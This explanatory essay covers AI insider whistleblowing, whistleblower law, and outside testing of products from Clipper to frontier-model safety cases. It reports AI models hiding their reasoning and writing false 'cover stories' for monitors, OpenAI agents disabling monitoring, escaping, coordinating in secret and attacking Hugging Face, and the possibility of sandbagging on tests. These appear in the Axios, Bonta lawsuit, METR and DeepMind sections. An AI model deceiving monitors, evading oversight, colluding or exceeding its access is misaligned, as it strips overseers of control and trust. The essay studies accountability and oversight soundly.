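Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise it, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox. Anyone who refused, or who signed and later broke the promise, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned as part of their pay, which for some was worth millions of dollars. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee who said nothing was content or bound by contract.

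Altman said he hadn't known about the clause on equity and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity. Piper then published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to do so, some with his signature. OpenAI dropped the threat to vested equity and released most former employees from their promise not to criticise the company, though they still had to protect confidential information. In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged staff from going to regulators.

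On 4 June 2024, thirteen people published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance* (2024) lists five former OpenAI employees who signed by name: Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright, Jacob Hilton and Daniel Ziegler. One current and one former employee of Google DeepMind also signed. The other six, current or former OpenAI staff, signed anonymously. Kokotajlo said the current employees feared retaliation.

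They had four requests for companies that build advanced AI:

- Don't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and don't punish critics by taking away money they have earned.
- Set up an anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns about risk to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
- Let staff raise such concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
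- Don't retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information about risks after the other routes have failed.

The last request was the most demanding, because a company that agreed to it would let its employees decide when the other routes had failed. OpenAI told The New York Times that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to its record on safety. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that the company also set up an anonymous hotline, and predicted that readers would interpret the letter according to what they already thought of the AI safety movement. That was likely, since the signatories asked for a right to disclose information but disclosed almost none. However, they couldn't reasonably be expected to start with examples if they thought their contracts prevented them from giving any.

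### What the law protects

The signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. A year later, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, recommended clear protection for whistleblowers as one way to make the industry more transparent. California passed SB 53, its law on frontier developers, that September.

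Two other sets of rules deal with the same problem. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US Senate in May 2025, with sponsors from both parties. The European Union extended its existing Whistleblower Directive to cover its AI Act. (A directive is an EU law that each member state has to write into its own.)

| | SB 53 (California) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) | EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive |
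|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Employees of frontier developers whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, and contractors | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors, former staff and job applicants |
| **What they may report** | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of federal law involving AI, a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger to the public, or a security lapse that could let someone steal the technology | A breach of the AI Act |
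| **To whom** | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or a superior | The employer, a national authority or the EU's AI Office, and in limited cases the public |
| **Status in December 2026** | In force since 1 January 2026 | Apparently not passed | Due to apply from 2 August 2026, through national law |

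The bill apparently hadn't passed by late October, when House Democrats were still asking Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers, an odd request if federal law already protected them. If it hasn't passed when the new Congress sits in January 2027, it lapses and someone has to reintroduce it.

SB 53 would protect the two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring only if their jobs involve managing risk, so an ordinary engineer who noticed the problem might not qualify. They would also need reasonable cause to believe that the problem posed a danger from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The attack on Hugging Face did not cause harm on that scale. They might have a stronger case if they argued that OpenAI had broken its own published safety framework, because SB 53 requires large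 developers to follow theirs. The federal bill would be easier for them to use, since it has no threshold of deaths or damage and covers everyone who works for the company. In Europe they would need to identify a duty in the AI Act that the company had breached, and European law would probably be little help to someone fired in San Francisco.

None of these rules clearly covers talking to outside safety researchers, which is what the three fired researchers say they were doing. Redwood and METR are private organisations, so a conversation with them isn't a report to a regulator. SB 53 doesn't protect a source who briefs a newspaper, and the federal bill wouldn't either. The European rules come closest to the fourth request in the Right to Warn letter. They can protect someone who goes public after officially reporting a breach and getting no adequate response in time, or who has good reason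 to think the public is in imminent danger.

The second request was more successful in California. SB 53 requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports and pass those reports to their directors at least once a quarter. This resembles what the signatories wanted, but many companies in other industries already had such hotlines, so the similarity is weak evidence that the letter had any influence.

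Older laws also help in some cases. Californian employees can report suspected lawbreaking to the government whether or not their job involves AI risk. American securities law protects employees of listed companies who report fraud on shareholders, and Anthropic's staff became eligible when the company went public in November 2026. But an employee who thinks a model is dangerous would have to present that concern as a claim that the company misled its investors.

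### More than two dozen sources

On 24 November 2026 Axios published the report that *The New Voice of Ukraine* relayed. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the newest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests the models had become hard or even impossible to contain or control. The most advanced sometimes hid their reasoning, or wrote a false "cover story" for it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and staff who knew the models feared that their bosses would put profit first.

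Mills named none of these people. Some were outside the companies, and readers couldn't tell how many of the two dozen worked inside them, or how many had seen the models firsthand. Mills didn't say which model had hidden its reasoning, how often, or in what test. "Difficult, if not impossible" to control might describe a model that escaped from a well-built testing environment, or one that sometimes ignored an instruction. The most alarming quotation is a researcher's prediction that models smarter than people will succeed in tricking them, which would have made as much sense ten years earlier.

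Two dozen sources make it unlikely that one resentful employee invented the story. But they don't amount to two dozen separate observations, because coworkers talk to each other, and ten of them may tell a reporter about the same frightening test.

Readers could check some of the background. OpenAI had already disclosed that its agents could disable monitoring. Bonta's lawsuit, filed eight days before the Axios report, accused the company of developing models that concealed their misbehaviour and tried to deceive monitors. This was also an allegation, but he will have to support it in court. Public evidence also supported the claim that unreleased models were unusually powerful. Mills mentions that an Anthropic mathematician had presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, with the help of an unreleased model.

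A reader wary of criti-hype might wonder whether all this was advertising, but if it was, it didn't impress investors. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* relays that Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price for the first time that morning, in premarket trading.

In the replies that Mills quotes, neither company denied the main claim. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and mentioned a delay to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for a recent model. Six days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying pretraining of a new model by at least six weeks, as The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports. Anthropic had apparently told Axios about this delay before the article came out, so the decision probably wasn't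 a response to the article. The employees may still have caused the delay by arguing inside the company, but nothing on record shows that they did.

Legislators responded within a day. Mills (2026) collected their reactions in a follow-up, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*. Senator Mark Kelly wanted independent examiners inside the companies, Chris Van Hollen said Congress had to step up, and Bernie Sanders called for a pause in advanced AI development. Brian Schatz said that with the alarm "nearly universal", it was indefensible to leave the matter until next year. The original report doesn't support that phrase. It described a disagreement among insiders, some of whom thought the problem could be fixed, and two dozen people are a small fraction of the staff of two large companies.

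None of these statements put a rule in place. By 4 December, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) was describing AI rules as an opportunity for the Democrats once they retook Congress the following year, the delay Schatz had objected to. The chief executive senators questioned that week was Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

Casar gave the most practical response, saying that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees. A congressional committee could put them under oath, ask which model and which test they meant, and hear the answers in private if trade secrets were involved. That would resolve most of what readers of the Axios report couldn't check. The 20 Democrats who wrote to Altman in October sent him 11 sets of questions, due by 13 November, but as members of the minority they could not make him answer. From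 January their party will control the committees that can issue subpoenas.

### What an employee can't see

Sometimes nobody inside a company has the crucial fact. According to California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face, days after the attack began. Bonta alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had got out and were misusing other people's computers. An engineer who noticed one such sign might have taken it for an ordinary bug, with no way of knowing what other teams had seen.

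Even a well-placed employee sees only part of the company. Kokotajlo could count the long-term safety staff who had left OpenAI by August 2024, but he couldn't say why all of them had left. He suspected they shared his view that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready for it. His count deserves more trust than his explanation, and "fairly close" is a forecast he couldn't have settled by examining the models of 2024.

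Insiders may also misunderstand what they see, or reporters may misunderstand the insiders. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called The Information's story about Astra "confused". The source may have got the design wrong, or Pachocki may have been protecting a secret. In the same post he worried about starting an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor, which suggests that the story had some basis.

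Even an employee who has understood everything correctly may be unable to publish the proof, because developers guard the design of their models more closely than almost anything else. When Anthropic gave METR's staff nearly the same access as its own employees, it told its employees not to discuss model architectures with METR. The three researchers fired by OpenAI say they warned the company about possible new designs that would make models more capable and harder to understand or control. To prove it, they would have to publish the designs, which is close to what OpenAI suspected them of doing.

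## Proving a fault by testing from outside

An employee who knows about a fault may have to break a contract to prove it, but someone outside the company can sometimes prove it by testing the product. Readers then don't have to trust the tester, because anyone with access to the product can repeat the test.

The tester first needs access, which may mean buying the product, borrowing it or paying to use it over the internet. The tester then chooses a test, and the best tests could show a specific claim by the maker to be false. The tester publishes the method, so that others can repeat it and look for mistakes, and names the product, so that customers know whether the result concerns them. The maker should get a chance to respond, preferably before publication, since the tester may have got something wrong and some faults are dangerous to reveal before they are fixed. Some months later the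 tester repeats the test to see whether anything has changed.

Security researchers have long looked for flaws in other people's systems in roughly this way. In 1994, one of them showed that a chip the US government was promoting could be made to do the opposite of what the government wanted.

### The Clipper chip

Encryption scrambles a call or a message so that only the intended recipient can understand it. Criminals can use it too, which worried the FBI. In April 1993 the government proposed an encryption chip, Clipper, that would give the public a strong cipher and still let the police listen. Each chip had its own secret key. Two agencies would each hold half of a copy of that key, and investigators with authority to tap a line could combine the halves. This was called key escrow. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, designed the cipher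 and kept it secret.

The secrecy left critics with little to test. Matt Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that most objections were either political, such as why anyone should trust the government with the keys, or impossible to settle without classified information. He was then a young researcher at Bell Laboratories, part of AT&T, the only company that brought out a full product based on the system, so he was an insider at the company selling the phones but not at the agency behind the chip. He asked what would stop someone from using the strong cipher while shutting the police out, which he could answer with the hardware alone.

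At the start of each conversation, the sender's chip transmitted a 128-bit block for the police to intercept. The block contained the chip's serial number, an encrypted copy of the key for that conversation, and a 16-bit checksum, a short number for detecting errors. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had received a valid block. But it could only verify the checksum, because it didn't have the sender's secret key, which it needed to check the serial number and the encrypted key. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a random block passes about once in 65,536 attempts. Someone could feed random blocks to a chip until it accepted one, then hold a conversation encrypted with the NSA's cipher while sending a meaningless block for the police to intercept.

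The NSA supplied the equipment for this experiment. When agency staff visited Bell Labs to answer questions about Clipper, Blaze and a colleague asked, half joking, whether they could post a summary to an online forum, and the staff agreed. The forum was full of attacks on Clipper and the government, but the summary was factual. A week later the agency invited Blaze to its headquarters. He came home with permission to publish his results and sample cards that plugged into an ordinary computer and contained a newer version of the chip.

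He sent a draft to the NSA in the spring of 1994. Somebody leaked it to The New York Times, which ran the story at the top of its front page. Some AT&T executives couldn't see why an employee would publish it, but the managers of Bell Labs backed him.

NIST, the federal standards institute, replied for the government on 2 June with its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*. It didn't deny the flaw. It quoted the draft's own caveats that the trick could take 28 minutes, too long for setting up a phone call, and didn't weaken users' privacy. It also claimed that government researchers had known about the weakness and accepted it, and that anyone wanting to avoid a wiretap could more simply use another device. The point about phone calls was fair, though half an hour matters much less for an email. The remark about other devices was odd coming from the government, because critics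 had been asking all along why criminals would use a chip that the police could listen to.

Even so, the two sides now agreed that a user could keep the police out, and argued instead about how much that mattered.

The flaw probably didn't matter much to Clipper's fate, because the chip already had many opponents. CPSR, an organisation of computer professionals that campaigned against it, delivered a petition to the White House in April 1994, weeks before the flaw became front-page news. CPSR wrote in the petition that several hundred people had opposed the plan in a formal consultation and less than a handful had supported it. *Clipper Petition Delivered to White House* (1994) lists the eminent cryptographers Whitfield Diffie, Martin Hellman and Ronald Rivest among the signatories, along with people at more than 1,300 companies.

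For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 people from government, industry and campaign groups about why key escrow failed. Most gave a large share of the credit to the technology industry, led by Microsoft. The industry had argued that foreigners wouldn't buy American products if the US government could get at the keys. None of those interviewed named Blaze's research as the decisive factor. Jarvis and Martin also note that the government was still pursuing key escrow in 1997, three years after the flaw became public, and conclude that technical arguments had a minor effect at most.

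The point about dates is weaker than it looks, because the flaw was in one design and by 1996 the government had moved on to another, in which private firms would hold the keys. The government's persistence shows that officials still liked the general idea, which a flaw in one chip could hardly have refuted. The interviews have the usual problem that lobbyists like to claim success. A former technical director at the NSA gave most of the credit to court rulings and hadn't noticed much influence from industry. Technical criticism also helped the other opponents. In 1997 leading cryptographers reported that any such system would be expensive and less secure. Jim Dempsey, who worked for the industry-funded group that coordinated their report, told Jarvis and Martin that the report stopped officials from simply asking the public to trust them.

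Blaze thinks his paper may have hastened the Clipper chip's end, but that the chip would have failed anyway because it needed special hardware for a job that software could increasingly do for almost nothing.

### Gender Shades

A test is more likely to change a product when the maker can fix the fault and wants to keep its customers. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that classify photographed faces as male or female. IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (whose program was called Face++) offered them to software developers over the internet, so the researchers could test them as ordinary customers.

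The usual collections of test photographs were poorly suited to finding the fault because about 80% of the people in one and 86% in another had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru built a new collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each face one of six standard skin types, and the researchers counted the three darkest as "darker".

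The worst program was wrong about 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none was wrong about more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. A single average would have hidden most of this gap. Microsoft's overall error rate was only 6.2%, but its rates for the best- and worst-served groups were nearly 21 percentage points apart.

The companies received the paper in December 2017 with their names removed, and the version naming them was published in February 2018. Gebru, who lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over another paper, was working for Microsoft's research division when she helped audit Microsoft. The error rates would have been the same even if a sceptic had objected to her employer, as one could also have objected to Blaze's salary from AT&T.

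Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the audit in August 2018 with the same photographs. By then all three companies had released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about six months. The researchers also tested Amazon and Kairos, a smaller company, for the first time.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 |
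|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% |

At the named companies, error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Microsoft cut the gap between its best- and worst-served groups to 1.5 points, and Megvii cut its gap from 33.7 points to 3.6. IBM halved its gap, but it was still nearly 17 points. Amazon's program, meanwhile, misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%.

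This is close to the kind of comparison that Dür recommends, but it has weaknesses. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may both have been improving too. Kairos wasn't fully separate from the first audit either. Its chief executive had responded to it in public, which is why Raji and Buolamwini chose the company. Error rates had been highest for darker-skinned women, so any general progress would have helped them most. Buolamwini was also measuring the effect of her own work.

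The evidence of influence is stronger for IBM. When the first audit came out, Buolamwini presented IBM's updated results alongside it, so IBM was plainly responding to her. For the other two companies, the timing and the comparison together make influence likely.

The researchers kept the photographs private between the two tests, which stopped the companies from training on them but also meant that anyone who wanted to check the result had to build a similar collection. In 2019 NIST, the same institute that had answered Blaze, found that related problems affected face recognition more broadly. That finding is better confirmation than a rerun by the same team.

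Lower error rates didn't settle whether the police should use such software at all. A company can fix the fault an audit measured and then sell the improved product to the same customers.

### Testing an argument

Outsiders can test a commercially available frontier model in much the same way, and Apollo Research and METR do so regularly. But developers' most serious claims are about what a model could do inside the company, with access that no customer gets, so outsiders often have only a document to examine.

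One such document is a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In 2025, Google DeepMind published one claiming that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. DeepMind reasoned that to do severe harm, a scheming model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and situational awareness, roughly a grasp of what it is and how people are watching it. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't have enough of these abilities.

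Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed the argument using a method from safety engineering in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it.

Some of the reviewers' findings were basic. DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm", or explained which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees might use the model and for what. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had relied on the safety case when deciding to deploy the model, or had written it as research.

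They also disputed the first step of the argument, DeepMind's reasoning that people under normal oversight can't cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In 2012, a mistaken software release at Knight Capital, a trading firm, sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. Access to an important system and a failure of the ordinary checks were enough to cause the harm in both cases, without any stealth.

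CrowdStrike is a good counterexample, with losses of perhaps $2 billion in Britain alone. Knight Capital is a poor one, because its losses fell below the $1 billion threshold the reviewers had set for severe financial harm. Both cases show that a harmful change can get past the checks, but because they were accidents, they are weaker evidence that a model could plan one without anybody noticing.

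On the second step, Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model couldn't do these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack the abilities in real use. For one thing, DeepMind hadn't ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

Barrett and colleagues found gaps in an argument, which doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. They say the gaps reflect the state of the whole field. They praised DeepMind for releasing its tests for anyone to use, but they analyzed the argument and evidence rather than rerunning the experiments. They had little contact with the company beyond a clarification at the start and its chance to comment on a draft at the end. The review came out in April 2026, when DeepMind already had newer models, and it doesn't report any changes the company made in response.

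Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, used only published documents to score the safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria. For each of the 780 scores, they published the relevant quotation, their reasons and a suggested improvement, so a company can point to the exact judgement it disputes. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. Independent oversight was one of the weak areas, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

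Companies could object to the standards, which come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and which one of the report's own authors had helped adapt for AI. They would have more trouble dismissing the finding that a company that copied its rivals' best existing practice on every point would have scored 54%, three times the median. But all these scores measure companies' written promises, and an outsider can't tell from the documents whether the promises are kept.

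### By invitation

Investigators need inside access to find out what happened within a company. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, published in August 2026, is the most important example so far. Testing a product could not have revealed that the attacking agents belonged to a larger group coordinating in secret. The investigators needed records of what the agents had done and how they had communicated, and OpenAI held most of them.

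The finding was useful because it gave the public an account of the agents' behaviour that OpenAI hadn't written alone. But other researchers can't repeat the inquiry as they could repeat Blaze's experiment, so they have to trust that METR read the records properly and that OpenAI handed over everything relevant. The records may have gaps that even OpenAI doesn't know about, since some of its agents had been able to disable monitoring. Hugging Face, which noticed the attack before OpenAI did, presumably has its own records, which would be the best check on the account.

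An inquiry after an accident also comes too late to prevent it. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to have outside evaluators work inside the company alongside its staff. METR had some practice at this kind of work. It had reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models in October 2025 and again in March 2026, and had more contact with Anthropic than Barrett's team had with DeepMind.

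Anthropic has since let in METR, and OpenAI has let in evaluators whom Zvi called "somewhat embedded." METR's staff have nearly as much access as employees, far more than outsiders had before. But Anthropic doesn't let its employees discuss model architectures with them, for obvious commercial reasons. A model's design may also affect how much of its reasoning people can read, as in the disputed story about Astra. An evaluator who can't ask about the design may learn that a model has become harder to monitor without learning why.

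Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. After OpenAI's firings, a cautious employee might answer an evaluator's questions but volunteer nothing.

### Who decides on access

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, call an evaluation independent if the evaluators can use their own judgement and publish their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the computers and money. The evaluators must also be able to run the tests, repeat them and continue testing over time. By this standard, an embedded evaluator may have extensive access and still not be independent.

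People can design part of a test without controlling it. In 2025 several governments' AI safety institutes jointly tested AI agents. Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated test data into Kiswahili, and were credited as co-authors. Singapore and Britain led the exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running any of the models. The documents don't show whether Kenya could have repeated the test alone. Adan and colleagues also studied 12 African projects, in which evaluators who designed a test but didn't control the computers, funding and model access never had more than partial independence.

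A company can close the account of an outsider who tests its model as an ordinary customer. Its terms of service may forbid the test, and in the United States a researcher who ignores them may face legal risk under the federal law against hacking. The outsider also sees only the model's inputs and outputs, which are not enough for many kinds of test. Researchers who rely on a developer for access may avoid findings that could lead the developer to withdraw it, even if nobody has ever threatened them.

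Blaze asked the NSA beforehand whether he could publish. If it had refused him the cards, he could still, with much more work, have removed the chip from an AT&T phone and connected it to his computer. Buolamwini and Gebru needed no special permission to take photographs or see inside the companies, because parliaments had published the portraits and the programs were on the market. Outsiders can't buy an unreleased model, so they can't test it if the developer refuses them access.

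One proposed remedy is a legal safe harbour for researchers, which Adan and colleagues trace to a 2024 paper by Longpre and colleagues. In the simplest version, a developer promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith or close their accounts, as long as they follow rules for reporting what they find. A legislature could also write the protection into law, which would be safer for researchers because a company can withdraw its promise. Developers reasonably fear that criminals will pose as researchers, so somebody has to decide who qualifies. A developer that decided alone could exclude its harshest critics.

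A safe harbour protects people who can already reach a model, but it doesn't give anyone access to a company's internal information. When a developer has good reason to keep evidence secret, Barrett and colleagues recommend that it at least disclose that the evidence exists, explain its role in the safety case, and show it to trusted reviewers where possible. They want reviewers to see more when a wrong decision could do more harm. They would also like developers to publish the rest of the safety case so that people the company didn't choose can look for mistakes.

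Adan and colleagues go further and want evaluators to control what they test, how they test it, what they publish and whether they can continue. That control depends partly on funding. They consider a charitable grant the evaluator's own while it lasts, but a developer's computing credits only partly so, because the developer can take them back. A law requiring audits could also stop companies from choosing their own evaluators. The September 2026 promises are voluntary, so Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their evaluators, and either could presumably end the arrangement after a report it didn't like.

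## Why a warning that costs the speaker is believed

Outsiders can't test most warnings from inside frontier developers, whereas they could test Matt Blaze's claims about the Clipper chip without having to trust him. When an employee says her company is heading for disaster but can't publish the proof, people who have never met her must decide whether to believe her. They tend to start by asking what she gains by saying it.

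If a speaker would have given the same warning whether or not it was true, the warning carries no information. But if she stands to lose a great deal by giving it, she probably means it. Economists call such an act a costly signal, which is informative because someone who didn't mean it would have too much to lose.

### The arithmetic of motive

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, puts this reasoning into numbers. In its odds form it is:

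odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance that the speaker would give this warning if the danger were real, divided by the chance that she would give it if there were no danger.

Suppose a listener starts out thinking that a danger has a 20% chance of being real, which means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Three people then warn him about it in the same words. All figures in this example are invented.

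| Who gives the warning | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with nothing at stake | 2 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Someone who pays dearly for giving it | 10 | 2.5 | 71% |
| Someone who gains by giving it | 1.2 | 0.3 | 23% |

Even the third warning should move the listener a little, so dismissing it because the speaker has a motive is also a mistake, though a small one. The ratio of ten is easier to get badly wrong. A speaker who sacrifices a lot to give a warning is unlikely to be lying, but sincere people will do the same for a false belief as readily as for a true one. Her warning deserves a ratio of ten only if she is also in a position to know whether it is true.

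A second problem is that listeners don't choose whom they hear about. Suppose, again with invented figures, that frontier developers employ 5,000 people, and that each has a 0.1% chance of quitting with a public warning even when there is no danger. The chance that none of them does is 0.999 to the power of 5,000, or about 0.7%. So at least one such exit is 99.3% likely, and reporters will find that person. The ratio of ten would hold for an employee the listener had picked out beforehand, but not for whoever happened to make the news.

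The number of exits matters more than one famous case. If real danger would triple each employee's chance of leaving this way, to 0.3%, the listener should expect about 15 exits with danger and five without. Learning that at least one person has left raises his estimate of the chance of danger only from 20% to 20.1%. Learning that exactly ten have left raises it from 20% to 40%, while learning that exactly five have left should lower it to below 1%. These figures assume that people decide independently, which they don't. Friends leave together, and one well-received exit makes the next one easier, so ten exits may represent only three or four separate judgements. Contracts like OpenAI's old exit agreements also hide some of the people who should be counted.

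### When a biased adviser is more useful

In *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), the political scientist Randall Calvert considered a politician who has to choose between two options and can consult an adviser, who will simply recommend one or the other. He showed that a politician who already leans towards one option can do better with an adviser who leans the same way than with a neutral one. The biased adviser will usually recommend what she wanted to do anyway. But when he recommends the opposite, the facts must have been strong enough to overcome his bias, so they should probably overcome hers.

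Suppose a minister will restrict a new AI model only if she thinks the danger is more likely real than not. Using the invented figures above, a neutral adviser's warning raises her estimate from 20% to 33%, which isn't enough, so nothing he says would change her decision. An adviser who likes the industry and hates regulation will rarely warn her, but if he does, her estimate rises to 71% and she restricts the model. She learns very little from his silence, since he would probably have kept quiet anyway.

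Calvert's minister has to know which way her adviser leans, and people disagree about which way AI companies lean. An AI executive might want to play down the technology's dangers to keep customers and regulators calm. He might also want to play them up, because a dangerous product sounds powerful or because he hopes for rules that will hurt his competitors. His warning is strong evidence if he leans toward playing the dangers down, but nearly worthless if he leans toward playing them up.

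### Convicts, prosecutors and Australians

Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams (1966) tested whether people discount speakers in this way, in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*. Participants read an argument for either tougher or more lenient courts, presented as the view of a prosecutor or of a convicted criminal, Joe "The Shoulder" Napolitano. When the criminal wanted leniency, he persuaded nobody and seems to have pushed some readers slightly the other way. When he argued against his own interest, for tougher courts, he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor, despite his terrible reputation.

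The experiment shows what people find convincing, but not that they were right to be convinced. The criminal presumably knew no more about sentencing policy when he argued against his own interests. The participants also had little at stake, unlike an engineer who hears that her life's work might kill people.

Research on how groups take criticism fits her case better. In *'It's OK if we say it, but you can't'*, Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson (2002) gave Australians comments about Australians, attributed either to another Australian or to a foreigner. The same criticism provoked less hostility when it was attributed to a fellow Australian. With praise, the source made little difference.

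In *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside*, Hornsey and Imani (2004) told some participants that a foreign critic of Australia had long experience of the country. These critics got about as cold a reception as foreigners without that experience, which suggests that people don't reject foreign critics mainly because they assume them to be ignorant. The reception seemed to depend on whether people thought the critic meant well by the group. In a separate study that year, Hornsey, Trembath and Gunthorpe found that Australian critics lost some of their advantage if they didn't seem to care much about Australia.

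If AI researchers react like this, a commentator who spends years learning to talk as they do may not get a friendlier hearing, though his fluency may help him to be right, as it helped Harry Collins with gravitational waves. An employee who resigns has a different problem, because colleagues may decide that she no longer cares about the company. But people identify more deeply with their nationality than with a job, and the experiments measured reactions to only a few sentences about national character, so they are limited evidence about AI researchers. They also don't show how the general public would react, because the public isn't part of the group being criticized. The convict experiment is a better guide to the public's reaction.

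### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation in seven posts on X on the evening of 8 September 2026 in California (9 September in Europe). He was 27 and British, and Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* describes him as a gifted mathematician who went to Cambridge and briefly tried commodity trading. He had done pretraining research for about three years, nearly all of it at OpenAI. The headline on Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) wrongly gave him three years at Anthropic, where he had worked for four months.

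Coxon wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were both "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that the researchers developing AI sincerely feared it might kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who spoke in measured terms to the press admitted their fear in private. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* gives the whole thread in Turkish translation. In the thread, Coxon says that many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped the danger, while those at Anthropic understood it but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they felt they had to get there first. He thought a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary.

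The resignation cost him money. Anthropic's staff had to stay six months before any equity vested, and he left two months short, he told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Ten weeks later Anthropic sold shares to the public at a $1.5 trillion valuation, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). Nobody has published the size of his grant, but even a modest one would have been worth a lot at that valuation.

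But he kept his OpenAI stock. At a Stanford event on 9 November, the political scientist Robert Reich asked him whether that hurt his credibility. Coxon agreed that it was "blood money" and explained, "I like money, bro," as NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports. After a few days of ridicule, he promised to give the stock's full value to AI safety organisations, though he didn't say which. A promise made under pressure is a weaker signal than the equity he had given up unprompted. Still, the stock gave him no obvious reason to exaggerate, because a shareholder who asks the government to slow his company down is arguing against his own financial interest, unless he thinks frightening talk raises the share price.

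In the interview with Mills, Coxon admitted that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He was worried about what would happen next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also rejects the word "whistleblower", saying he revealed no secrets and only repeated in public what researchers tell each other in private. So he gave up his equity to state an opinion. People who took the sacrifice as a sign that he had seen something terrible at Anthropic were assuming something he had denied.

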